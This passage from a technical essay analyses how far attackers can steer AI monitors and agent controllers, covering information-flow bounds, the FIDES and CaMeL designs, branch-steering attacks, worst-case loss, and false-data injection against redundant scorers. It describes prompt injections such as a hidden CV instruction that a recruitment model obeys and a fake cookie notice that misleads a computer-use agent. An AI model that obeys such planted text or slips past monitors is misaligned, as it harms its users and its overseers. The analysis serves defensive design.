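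The entry for a failed check follows a calculation in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026), which analyses packages of instructions and scripts for an AI agent, called skills. Software at a checkpoint reduces each tool call to the capability it uses, such as reading a file, and refuses any capability outside a declared list D. The result is always one of the |D| capabilities or a refusal, so it carries at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits, however an attacker has prompted the model. With ten declared capabilities, the limit is 3.46 bits. This limit covers only the choice of capability. If a permitted call also contains a web address that the model wrote, the address can carry more information, which must be counted separately.

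These figures don't depend on how the scorer works. A declared type, the format and range that software enforces on the output, sets an upper bound on the number of values an attacker can produce, because the software discards any value that fails the check. Metere notes that random variation in the scorer's answers can only lower the capacity.

The controller then narrows the flow further. If it has four actions and no memory, its choice carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits about the message, even when the scores carry 14.3. With X, S and A standing for the message, the scores and the action as before, and |S| and |A| for the numbers of possible scores and actions, the general bound is

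I(X;A) ≤ min(log₂ |S|, log₂ |A|).

The limit from the scores follows from the data processing inequality. In the shop, the limit is 2 bits because the controller has only four actions. If the scorer returned only "suspicious" or "not suspicious", the score would lower the limit to 1 bit, and the attacker could make a deterministic controller take at most two of the four actions.

The actual influence is often below the bound because the controller treats many scores alike. Sharma publishes the formula by which Gubernaut turns intensity I and valence v into a measure of provocation:

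P = I · max(0, −v).

P is zero whenever valence is zero or positive, which is the case for 10,201 of the 20,301 pairs at two decimals. Gubernaut responds to all of these pairs in the same way if the repetition score and the earlier conversation are the same, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing among them.

Some actions may also be unavailable at a given moment. Gubernaut can enter its recovery posture only after an inhibit episode, so at most three of its four postures are possible at the start of a conversation, a limit of 1.58 bits. But Gubernaut has a memory, so a score that leaves the posture unchanged now may change it later. The single-turn limit therefore does not bound what an attacker can achieve over many turns.

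### How tools make the count

The shop's threshold code is small enough to test on every pair of scores. Larger programs need a tool, and one approach is model counting, which means counting the solutions of a logical formula. ApproxFlow, a tool for programs written in the language C, works as follows, according to Biondi, Enescu and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Approximation of Quantitative Information Flow in Programs*:

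1. A program called a model checker translates the C code into a formula made of true-or-false variables. Each solution of the formula represents a possible run of the code.
2. The tool marks the variables that represent the output, so that two runs with the same output count once.
3. A counter estimates the number of different outputs. It splits the solutions at random into groups of roughly equal size, counts one group and multiplies by the number of groups.
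4. The base-2 logarithm of the estimate is the capacity.

Exact counting is often too slow. On a program that only halves a 32-bit number, an exact counter had not finished after two hours, while an approximate counter returned the correct 31 bits in about a second. Capacity is the logarithm of the count, so a count that is wrong by a factor of two changes the capacity by only one bit. On code from a network driver, allowing an error of that size made counting 100 to 1,000 times faster than a nearly exact setting did, and both settings gave 128 bits.

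ApproxFlow handles only programs without randomness, and it analyzes only a limited number of iterations of each loop, 32 by default. If a loop runs longer, the tool may miss some outputs and underestimate the attacker's influence, which is more dangerous for a defender than overestimating it.

A fuzzer runs a program on many partly random inputs and records the outputs. Blackwell and colleagues' fuzzer, NIFuzz, counts the different outputs that a secret can cause while everything else stays fixed. Every output in the count has actually occurred, so the logarithm of the count is a strict lower bound on the capacity. The method scales to large programs but not to large capacities, since confirming 30 bits would take more than a billion different outputs. For large flows, NIFuzz instead estimates the capacity by flipping bits of the secret and observing which bits of the output flip. Blackwell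 and colleagues tested it on 14 programs of up to 278,000 lines, and it found all the known leaks.

A developer could fuzz the shop's scorer in the same way, by sending it messages and recording the scores. If 90 of the 121 pairs appeared, the influence would be at least 6.49 bits, and the declared type limits it to 6.92. The 31 missing pairs could add less than half a bit, but they might still matter greatly if an attacker needed one of them.

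### Why a neural scorer's values are hard to enumerate

One suitable message is enough to prove that the scorer can return a given pair. Proving that it can never return that pair means ruling out every possible message, which is hard even in principle with a neural network. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) study feedforward networks, a simple kind that is also part of every transformer, the usual design for a language model. They ask whether some input that meets one set of linear constraints leads to an output that meets another. This question is NP-complete, which means no known method answers it quickly in every case. It stays NP-complete when the network computes with numbers of fixed, limited precision, as real hardware does.

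Counting is harder still. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) proves that counting the inputs for which a network satisfies a specified property is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, even for networks whose values are only 1 and −1. Influence is a count of outputs rather than inputs, but a developer who wanted to know how many messages lead to a low fraud score would face this problem directly. Both results concern the worst case, so a particular small network may be easy to analyse, although a language model with billions of parameters is unlikely to be.

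The feasible value set can also be smaller than the declared type. The last layer of a language model rates each possible token, and a scorer without randomness outputs the token with the highest rating. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) examines tokens that can never get the highest rating, whatever the input. Suppose the last layer receives a single number x and rates three tokens −x, 0 and x. The middle token ties with the others when x is 0 and loses to one of them at every other value. A scorer with a gap like this might never return a 5, although the type allows it. According to the paper, such gaps are rare in practice, so a developer should not rely on them to narrow the channel.

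Sampling gives a partial answer. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, work out how many samples are enough to find the outputs that a generative model can reach. They treat the model as a closed box, and if the output is continuous they first divide it into bins. With N possible values, the required number of samples is

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the samples then include every value that occurs with probability p or more. For the shop's 121 pairs, about 7,800 messages would be enough to find, with 95% confidence, every pair that occurs in at least 0.1% of messages.

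The guarantee covers only messages from the distribution the developer sampled. A pair that ordinary customers' messages produce once in ten million times will probably be missing from the sample, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately treat such rare values as negligible. But an attacker may search for the unusual wording that produces one. Lowering p to one in a million raises the required sample to about 7.8 million messages, but does not extend the guarantee to messages from outside that distribution.

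Some researchers estimate how much information flows through a language model without listing its outputs. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) treats each call to a model as a channel and sorts calls into five levels, ranging from outputs that reveal nothing about the input to outputs that preserve it in full. These levels help a developer trace untrusted data through a large application, but they don't show how many bits can pass through a particular scorer.

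Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, calculate flow in bits for one prompt at a time. Their method makes small changes to the model's internal representation of a passage and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. In their example, a recruitment model reads a CV containing a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and it complies. The method attributes 82 bits of flow to the instruction, 27 to the developer's prompt, which contains the real hiring criteria, and 16 to the rest of the text. A monitor could use this pattern as a warning that untrusted text had driven the decision.

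The 82 bits are an estimate of local information flow, meaning flow close to the prompt in question, not a count of feasible values. Calculating the exact mutual information is intractable for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues substitute a simpler channel with Gaussian noise that behaves similarly under small changes. They give a computer-checked proof that, under certain smoothness conditions, the result does not understate the true local flow. A low figure for one customer's message therefore does not limit what a very different message could do to the same scorer, whereas the declared type limits every message to 6.92 bits.

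## Why a few bits can still mean full control

A developer may trust a value because an attacker can set it to only a few possible values. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which seems too little to do much harm. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security policy based on this reasoning. The paper's system, Microsoft's FIDES, protects AI agents that read untrusted data and act through tools.

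### How FIDES treats a yes-or-no answer

FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Before the agent calls a tool with real consequences, such as one that sends money, software checks the labels. Under a strict policy, the software refuses the call if untrusted data influenced the choice of tool. To keep the planning model's context trusted, FIDES stores untrusted tool results in variables that the model can pass on without reading, as in Willison's pattern.

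Sometimes the planner has to know something about the hidden content before it can choose the next step. It can then put a question to a quarantined model and specify the type of answer it wants. Constrained decoding enforces the type by stopping the model from generating any token that would break the format. FIDES adds the type to the answer's label. The types form a lattice, an ordering in which any two members have a lowest member at or above both. FIDES orders them by information capacity:

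true or false ⊑ a choice among three options ⊑ free text,

where ⊑ means that the type on the left can carry no more information than the type on the right. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the higher of their types, and it counts as untrusted if either piece was.

A policy can therefore treat an untrusted yes-or-no answer differently from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues suggest that the policy may let the answer affect consequential actions, because the type limits the influence of untrusted data to one bit. In their example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create the calendar event. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns true or false. If the answer is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable, then passes it to the calendar tool.

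### What the AgentDojo results cover

Costa and colleagues evaluated FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. They compared it with a basic agent, whose model reads every tool result, and a variable-passing agent, whose model cannot look inside any variable. All three used GPT-4o.

| Agent | Successful injections without and with policy checks | Office tasks completed with checks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
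|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 → 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Variable-passing | 0 → 0 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES | 21 → 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every injection, even against the basic agent, so the advantage of FIDES was that it completed more tasks. With the checks on, it completed 8 percentage points more than the basic agent, averaged over the four environments, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1 model. Without the checks, the basic agent completed far more tasks, 84% on average with GPT-4o, but 152 injections hijacked it.

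The injection counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged not to be real injections. In some of these, AgentDojo had counted a tool call that the policy blocked. In others, the injected text changed what the agent told the user but not what it did, for example by adding praise for a tourist attraction.

These results do not test the one-bit exception. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the agent they evaluated because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it. The zeros come from strict policies that refused consequential calls once untrusted data had entered the planner's context. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) calls the exception an escape hatch that FIDES's "own evaluation leaves closed". It also objects that nobody could tell from a particular run whether an admitted value was a harmless exception or a real leak.

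### The case for endorsing small values

There are good reasons to want the exception. A true-or-false answer cannot specify a new recipient or a tool the planner had not considered. The planner also chooses the question, so an attacker who controls the answer cannot change what is asked.

A policy without such an exception rules out a lot of ordinary work. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as ones where the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. An agent that may never act on untrusted data cannot properly complete most of these tasks.

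Counting bits is also the right way to measure some dangers. An attacker trying to steal a 128-bit encryption key gains little from an answer that reveals one bit of it. When the controller sees only a few bits, a developer can also examine every outcome in advance, as with the shop's 121 pairs of scores. A yes-or-no answer can lead to at most two outcomes if everything else is fixed.

This last advantage depends on someone actually examining the outcomes. A policy that admits an answer because its type is small skips that step.

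### When one bit is the whole decision

A monitor that allows or blocks a request has one bit of output. An attacker who can choose that bit fully controls the monitor's decision, because there is nothing else to decide.

In an example from Costa and colleagues' appendix, a user asks an agent to look up a hotel in Paris and reserve a room if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the ratings and reviews, the planner receives only one bit, the word "true", and the agent makes the reservation. The strict policy for the reservation tool would not let the agent book after reading an untrusted value, so a secure version of this example needs the exception. An incorrect "true" would then commit the user to a room. The damage would be modest, but only because the user had already fixed the hotel and the dates.

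The meeting example gives the attacker more control. The yes-or-no answer determines whether the agent creates an event, but the untrusted email supplies the event's details through a variable. The one-bit limit therefore applies to the attacker's influence over whether the agent calls the tool, but not over what the call contains. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require trusted contents as well.

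Researchers knew of this problem long before language models. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) describes a service that holds old and new data and must not release the new data before an embargo ends. The program compares the time of the request with the end of the embargo, but the requester supplies the time, so an attacker can get the new data early by giving a false time. Although the comparison has only two results, controlling it gives the attacker the entire confidential file. Askarov and Myers say that the attacker controls the policy that the program enforces.

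### Control authority

To describe this power, it is necessary to say which actions the attacker can bring about as well as how many. Let M be the set of texts that serve the attacker's purpose, f the scorer and g the controller. The attacker's control authority is the set

C = { g(f(x)) : x ∈ M },

with everything else held fixed, including the thresholds, the earlier conversation and whether the customer has logged in.

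In the shop, M contains only messages that ask for a refund and might persuade the chatbot to grant it. This restriction matters because an attacker could easily get two zeros by remarking on the weather, but that message would not produce a refund. The scorer determines whether any message in M can get a low fraud score.

Askarov and Myers have a related concept, attacker impact. For a given series of changes to trusted data, it is the set of all attacks that would produce that series. A smaller set means a more powerful attacker, because fewer attacks lead to the same result. Control authority looks at the same relation from the other end and lists the results that at least one attack can produce. (Their similarly named "attacker control" concerns what an attacker can learn about secrets.)

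A score channel of b bits limits the size of C, because a controller without randomness can then take at most 2ᵇ different actions. But this limit never excludes a particular action from C. If we swap two of any controller's actions, so that it leaves the conversation alone wherever it used to end it and vice versa, the number of possible scores and actions stays the same, and so does every count of bits. Yet an attacker who could previously only get the conversation ended can now keep the refund tool.

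Suppose the shop replaces its two scores with a single verdict, "suspicious" or "not suspicious". The controller withdraws the refund tool if the verdict is "suspicious" and otherwise leaves the conversation alone. C shrinks from at most four actions to at most two. But the attacker has only lost the ability to get themselves passed to a member of staff or cut off, and a fraudster wouldn't want either outcome.

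Even a zero-bit channel may not be safe. If the scorer breaks and always returns "not suspicious", C contains only one action, the one the attacker wants. This is another case of suppression, and it can't be detected by counting the attacker's choices.

### Worst-case loss

Suppose the shop also lets the scorer choose the chat window's background colour from a list of 1,024 to suit the customer's mood. An attacker who controls this choice has ten bits of influence but can, at worst, make the window ugly or hard to read. Controlling the verdict gives an attacker only one bit, but that is enough to keep the refund tool. If we measured danger in bits, we would rate the colour choice ten times as dangerous as the verdict, even though an attacker can do more harm with the verdict.

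A better measure is the greatest loss among the actions that the attacker can reach:

worst-case loss = max loss(a), over all actions a in C.

If the chatbot can refund up to $500 per conversation, an attacker could cause a loss of up to $500 by controlling the verdict, but could cause almost no loss by controlling the colour.

The loss from an action has to include whatever can follow from it. Leaving a conversation alone causes no loss by itself, but the chatbot then reads the attacker's message and may issue the refund, and a cautious developer assumes that it will. Lowering the refund limit to $50 therefore cuts the worst-case loss to $50, without changing the scorer, the controller or any count of bits.

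Needless restrictions can be costly too. If the scorer reads product reviews, for example, a rival might write reviews that cause the shop to end honest customers' conversations, so the list of losses should then include lost sales.

If the developer doesn't know which scores an attacker can reach, they can still find an upper bound on the loss by running the controller on every permitted score and taking the greatest loss among the resulting actions. For a monitor, those actions always include "allow", since a monitor that never allowed anything would be useless. The upper bound is therefore at least as high as the loss with no monitor. The monitor may still stop most attackers in practice, but only limits on what "allow" permits can provide a guarantee that holds however badly the scorer fails.

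Measuring worst-case loss, unlike counting bits, requires someone to put a value on each outcome, and people may disagree about how a privacy breach compares with a lost sale. For many decisions a rough ranking is enough, as in the refund and colour examples.

### Steering between approved actions

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attacker can do without adding any new action. It describes a computer-use agent, which operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The agent's planner writes a complete plan, with branches for different situations, before it sees the screen. At each branch, a quarantined model answers a true-or-false question, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and software follows the matching branch. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, so an attacker might get many one-bit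 choices in a single run.

An attacker cannot make this agent take a step that is missing from the plan, but can falsify what the quarantined model reports, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent followed its normal routine for cookie notices and clicked through to the attacker's site. This attack used more than one bit because the quarantined model also supplied the position to click.

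*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several cooperating agents and accepts the same limit. Untrusted data can select an existing branch but cannot create one. The paper does not count selecting a branch as a violation of control-flow integrity, the guarantee that an agent takes only steps from its approved plan. An agent can therefore fully meet this guarantee while an attacker chooses which approved step it takes.

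*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports 74 attacks against each of two existing designs. In the first, a single model reads the screen and chooses every action. In the second, by Foerster and colleagues, the planner never sees the screen. The attacks succeeded 67 times against the first and 65 times against the second, so isolating the planner prevented hardly any of them.

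Zingrillo and colleagues then built COBRA, which keeps the isolated planner but attaches limits to each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. The limits specify which sites the agent may contact, which operations it may perform and which values it may send. None of 199 attacks succeeded, including the original 74. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 174 of the 199 succeeded. When nobody was attacking, COBRA completed 97% as many tasks as the isolated planner.

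COBRA does not check whether the condition for a branch is true, so an attacker may still be able to choose the branch. It protects by restricting what the agent can do on that branch, which is the same approach as lowering the refund limit. Many of the attacks in the experiment changed a destination or a value in a request instead of a true-or-false answer, so 65 out of 74 is not the success rate for flipping a single bit.

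A further test, on 19 attacks from another benchmark, shows how precisely a developer has to describe the actions. When COBRA restricted only which sites the agent could contact, 14 attacks succeeded. Posting a comment on GitLab, a code-sharing site, and adding a key that gives someone access to the code both count as contacting GitLab, so a list of reachable actions that contained only "contact GitLab" would have hidden the dangerous one. When COBRA also restricted the operations on each site, none of the attacks succeeded.

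### Why noise lowers capacity more than danger

A developer might try to weaken the attacker's control by making the score less reliable. Suppose a binary score flips at random 10% of the time, whichever value the scorer chose. Its capacity is

1 − H(0.1) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits,

where H(0.1) is the entropy of an event with a probability of 10%. The noise has removed almost half the capacity. But an attacker who can make the scorer choose "not suspicious" still gets that verdict through to the controller 90% of the time.

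| Chance of a flip | Capacity | Chance that the attacker gets the wanted verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 100% |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 75% |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 60% |
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% |

The two columns differ because capacity measures how fast someone can send a long message with almost no errors. Noise greatly reduces that speed because the sender must use much of the channel to correct mistakes. The attacker doesn't need to send a long message, only to get one favourable verdict.

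With a refund limit of $500, a 10% chance of a flip lowers the expected loss from a successful manipulation to $450, but the worst-case loss is still $500. Noise also harms honest customers, one in ten of whom would lose the refund tool for no reason. When the scorer or controller involves randomness, the developer needs to know both which actions the attacker can reach and the highest probability the attacker can give each one.

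### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang made an early version of this argument about leaks of secret information in *Covert Channels* (1994). A covert channel is a way of communicating that a computer system's designers did not intend. Security analysts usually judged such a channel by its capacity, and Moskowitz and Kang showed that this could be badly misleading.

Suppose a channel sends one bit at a time without error, but each bit takes twice as long as the one before. The first bit takes 1 unit of time, the second 2, the third 4, and so on, so sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units. The average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), approaches zero as the message gets longer, so the channel's capacity is zero. Yet it delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 units of time. A simpler example is a channel that sends 100 bits perfectly in its first unit of time and only noise afterwards. It also has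 zero capacity, but 100 bits may be all a spy needs.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed a small message criterion to go with capacity. The criterion defines what a system's owners will tolerate by a message's length in bits, the time it takes to send, and how faithfully it arrives. They did not set general thresholds, but suggested that owners tighten the criterion for more sensitive information.

For the shop's noisy verdict, the three quantities are one bit, one customer message and 90% fidelity. A shop that could not accept those values would reject the design, even though the verdict's capacity is only 0.53 bits. The criterion avoids the error of averaging over long messages, but it would give the same three values for a binary choice of background colour. The shop still needs the worst-case loss to show what the short message can do.

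Another example in the paper involves a database that accepts an update only if every user with a higher security clearance agrees. One of these users can leak information to the person requesting the update by voting yes or no. The other users add noise because they sometimes vote no for their own reasons. If there are 13 others and each votes no 10% of the time, the leak's capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.15. Honest updates then need almost five attempts on average. The noise slows the leak, but the user can still block any update with certainty by voting no.

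## Manipulating the scorer as a sensor

Whether a fraudster can keep the refund tool depends on the scores the scorer gives fraudulent requests. Control engineers would call the scorer a sensor because it turns something the controller cannot observe, such as a customer's intention to cheat, into a number. They have studied faulty sensors for decades, including sensors that an attacker has tampered with.

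A scorer can mislead the controller in three ways. It may follow instructions in the text it scores, such as a hidden line that says to return two zeros. It may be sensitive to wording that should not matter, so that two messages with the same request and facts get different fraud scores because one is more formal. Or it may measure the wrong thing accurately, as when a score for how suspicious a message sounds misses a fraudster with a plausible story.

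These failures need different remedies. Training a model to ignore instructions in its data makes it less likely to follow them, and a developer can check whether wording affects the scores by rephrasing test messages and comparing the results. Neither helps when the scorer measures the wrong thing, because the scorer is then working as its developer intended.

### Tone instead of intent

Gubernaut's development record contains two examples of a scale that measured the wrong thing. The controller keeps a running measure of tension, which Sharma calls arousal, and updates it after every message:

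arousal ← arousal + g·P − d,

where P is the provocation in the latest message, g sets how heavily provocation counts, and d is the fixed amount by which arousal falls each turn. In the first version, P depended on the intensity score alone.

Sharma tested this version on a scripted conversation in which the user provokes the chatbot for four turns and then apologises for three. Arousal should have fallen during the apologies, but it rose. A sincere apology can be as intense as an insult, so the scorer was not wrong, but the controller had no way to distinguish the two.

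To fix this, Sharma added the valence score and counted only hostile intensity as provocation. Suppose an insult and an apology both have an intensity of 0.7, with valences of −0.8 and +0.5. The first version would have treated them alike. With the formula P = I · max(0, −v), the insult scores 0.56 and the apology 0. Sharma repeated the test with newly worded apologies to avoid fitting the change to the old ones. Arousal fell on every apologetic turn.

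The chatbot's replies stayed defensive even after arousal had fallen, so Sharma later added the recovery posture to tell the chatbot's model that the earlier tension was over. The controller then began to select this posture during attacks, so Sharma allowed it only when the latest message had a valence of zero or more. Sharma recorded in advance that this condition would not solve the case of a hostile message in a warm tone, which can still read as friendly because valence "measures tone, not intent".

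A politely worded threat adds nothing to arousal. If it arrives soon after an inhibit episode, it can also trigger the recovery posture, in which the controller instructs the model to relax while the attack continues. A more accurate scorer would not prevent this, because the threat's tone is in fact friendly. Tone may be a good enough proxy for a system meant to keep chatbots calm, but it would be a poor guide for the shop, where a fraudster has good reason to be polite.

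It is also unclear how much Gubernaut's settings depend on the model used as its sensor. Sharma used the same small Claude model as the scorer in every run of the main experiment, and acknowledges that the controller may be tuned to how that model rates intensity and hostility. A planned experiment will replace the Claude scorer with one from another company and with an open-weight model.

### False readings that agree with each other

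A common defence against a bad sensor is to install more sensors than necessary and check whether their readings agree. Power grid operators do this when estimating voltages across the network. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker can defeat the check completely.

They describe the readings by the equation

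z = Hx + e.

Here x is a list of n unknown quantities, z is a list of m readings, and e is a list of small measurement errors. H is a matrix of fixed numbers that specifies how each reading depends on each unknown. The operator's software calculates x̂, the estimate of x that best fits the readings, and then the residual z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate doesn't explain. If the length of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold, the software reports a bad reading.

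Now suppose an attacker adds a list of errors, a, to the readings. If a = Hc for some list c, the false readings are exactly those that the sensors would give if the true state were x + c. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the same as before. The check detects only disagreement among the readings, and these false readings agree with one another as well as the honest ones did. The attacker can make c as large as they like.

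In the simplest case, three sensors measure the same quantity. Suppose the shop runs three equally reliable scorers on each message, and each returns a fraud score from 0 to 10. There is one unknown, H is a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the mean of the three scores. Let the alarm threshold be 3.

| Readings | What the attacker changed | Estimate | Length of residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
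| 8, 7, 9 | Nothing | 8 | 1.41 | No |
| 2, 7, 9 | One reading | 6 | 5.10 | Yes |
| 2, 1, 9 | Two readings | 4 | 6.16 | Yes |
| 2, 1, 3 | All three, by −6 | 2 | 1.41 | No |

In this case Hc is the list (c, c, c), so the attacker has to change all three readings by the same amount to leave the residual unchanged. Changes small enough to stay under the threshold also raise no alarm, and they can add up over many turns. Liu and colleagues prove that, with m sensors and n unknowns, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 sensors can always find an error that leaves the residual unchanged. Here m is three and n is one, so m − n + 1 is three.

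In a real grid, the attacker may need to control only a small share of the sensors, because each unknown affects only some of them. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that controlling 10 well-chosen meters was usually enough to put a specific error into the estimate of one chosen unknown. They stress that such an attack is difficult, since the attacker must know H and must alter the readings before the software processes them. The first requirement is easier for the shop's attacker, who has nothing to find out about H because all three scorers estimate the same thing.

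An alarm doesn't show which reading is false, so grid software looks for readings whose removal makes the rest agree. *Optimal Data Attacks on Power Grids* (2015) points out that this repair can backfire. If the attacker has altered more than half of the sensors that a false state would affect, the software may discard the readings from the unaltered ones. With the readings 2, 7 and 9, removing the 2 leaves a pair that agree fairly well, and the estimate returns to 8. With 2, 1 and 9, the only way to leave a pair that agree is to remove the 9, which is the one unaltered reading. The estimate becomes 1.5, which is worse than the mean of 4 the software started with.

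### Fewer than half

No cleverer repair could solve this problem in general. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows that no method can tolerate an attacker who controls half or more of the sensors, if nobody else knows which sensors are corrupted and a corrupted sensor can report any value.

For example, if two of four sensors report 8 and the other two report 2, the true value may be 8 with the second pair corrupted, or 2 with the first pair corrupted. Both explanations involve two corrupted sensors and fit the data perfectly, so no calculation can determine which is correct.

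For readings taken at one moment, the exact condition is that every possible change in the unknown quantities must alter the readings of more than 2q sensors. If some change altered only 2q readings, an attacker could falsify half of those, and the result would look the same as if the change had happened and the attacker had falsified the other half. Since no change can alter more than p readings, 2q must be less than p. The largest such q is ⌈p/2 − 1⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, so the limit is one corrupted sensor out of three or four, and two out of five or six.

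This is an upper limit, and a particular system may tolerate fewer corrupted sensors. If an unknown quantity affects only two of a hundred sensors, corrupting one of those two is enough to leave its value in doubt. Repeated readings can help to reach the limit when the system changes over time in a known way, but Fawzi and colleagues show that they never raise it. Their model assumes that the same sensors stay corrupted throughout.

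The most tolerant method looks for the estimate that requires the fewest corrupted sensors to explain the data. This is too slow to compute for large systems, so Fawzi and colleagues replace it with a method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies. For several readings y₁, …, yₚ of one quantity at one moment, this means choosing the x that minimises

|y₁ − x| + |y₂ − x| + … + |yₚ − x|,

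and the solution is the median. By their test for when the replacement works, the median of a single quantity tolerates any number of corrupted readings below half, which is as many as any method can.

Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent uses the median of its reviews' support scores in this way. Suppose a product has five reviews with honest scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and a rival replaces some of them with reviews that score 0.

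| False reviews | Scores in order | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 1 of 5 | 0, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 2 of 5 | 0, 0, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 3 of 5 | 0, 0, 0, 7, 8 | 0 | 3.0 |

One false review does not change the median. Two can, but as long as fewer than half of the reviews are false, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest scores. With three, the rival chooses the median. Three scores of 0 make it 0, and three scores of 4 would make it 4. The mean falls steadily with each false review, so it is easier to move with just one but, in this example, harder to push to zero.

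In Jacob and colleagues' experiment, the attacker altered only one review of each target product. If a product had three or more reviews, the median would have limited the damage even if the quarantined model had obeyed the attacker's text.

A rival on a real site would add reviews instead of replacing them. The rival would need six false reviews to control the median for a product with five honest ones, but only two for a new product with one honest review. The agent also sees the number of reviews, which can mislead it because eleven reviews, six of them false, look more reliable than five honest ones. The relevance score does not remove bad reviews. The agent takes the median of the relevance scores separately, so an irrelevant review still counts in full towards the median for support.

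### Why extra scorers may add little

The median protects the shopping agent because different people write the reviews, and a rival has to produce each false one. But the same quarantined model scores them all. If it scored every review of a certain kind of product three points too low, the median would also be three points too low. This error has the form Hc, even though no attacker is involved.

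The shop's three scorers also share an input, a customer message that the attacker writes in full. On a power grid, by contrast, the attacker has to gain control of each meter separately, and the meters may be in different buildings. The redundancy limit applies to the number of corrupted sensors, and a single message can corrupt none of the scorers or all of them at once.

Extra scorers help more with some kinds of failure than others. If the message contains text addressed to the scorer, one model may obey it while another does not, and the disagreement raises an alarm. Models may also differ in how sensitive they are to irrelevant wording. But if the scorers accurately measure how suspicious a message sounds, and the message sounds innocent, all three will return low scores, and their agreement is no evidence that the customer is honest.

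Models built on the same base model are likely to share weaknesses as well, because they share most of their training. Suppose each of three scorers misses 10% of fraudulent messages. If their mistakes were independent, at least two of the three would miss the same message 2.8% of the time. If they always missed the same messages, the figure would be 10%, and the second and third scorers would add nothing. The 2.8% figure also assumes that fraudsters write their messages without regard to the scorers, but an attacker can try different messages until one gets past two scorers at once.

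Models with different bases may also be sensitive to the same text. Štorek and colleagues estimated how much each passage of a prompt influences a model's output. They found that estimates from a small model also identified the influential passages for larger models and for models from other families, even when the small model was 200 times smaller. They were testing whether a developer could monitor a model without access to its internals, and did not measure whether different scorers make the same mistakes. Still, if different models respond strongly to the same passages, a developer should not assume that their errors are independent.

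Asking one scorer the same question several times helps even less, because it averages out random variation in the answers but leaves any effect that the text has on every answer.

A more independent sensor would take its input from something the attacker does not write. The shop's order database records whether anyone bought the goods, and a customer cannot change that record by choosing their words. In the three-sensor example, one reading that the attacker cannot alter rules out any error of the form (c, c, c), so a large manipulation of the other two would always raise an alarm. The shop would also know which reading to trust, which it could not learn from the consistency check alone.

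### Measuring sensitivity near one message

A developer who wants to know how strongly a scorer responds to wording can use Štorek and colleagues' method, Geometric Information Flow (GIF). This is the method that attributed 82 bits of flow to the instruction hidden in a candidate's CV. It arrives at such figures in three steps:

1. A language model begins by turning each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. GIF considers small random changes to the embeddings of one passage, with the rest of the prompt held fixed. The variance of these changes is τ.
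2. From the slopes of the model's internal calculations, GIF works out how far each small change would move the probabilities of the next token. A matrix M summarises the result. Its eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, measure how sensitive the output is to changes in different, mutually perpendicular directions.
3. The estimated flow is the sum of ½ log₂(1 + τλᵢ) over all the directions.

If the output responded to changes in only one direction, with λ = 3, the flow at τ = 1 would be ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit. At τ = 5 it would be ½ log₂ 16, or 2 bits. The number of bits, including the 82 for the hidden instruction, therefore depends on the chosen size of the changes as well as on the model. Figures for different passages are comparable when τ is the same.

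The proof that GIF does not understate the local flow allows for an error term that becomes negligible compared with τ as τ approaches zero. It assumes that the model's response is nearly linear close to the original embeddings. Both the assumption and the conclusion concern small changes around one prompt.

An attacker doesn't have to make small changes. Replacing a word causes a jump in the embedding at that position, and adding a sentence changes the number of embeddings, which GIF holds fixed. The attacker can also write an entirely different message.

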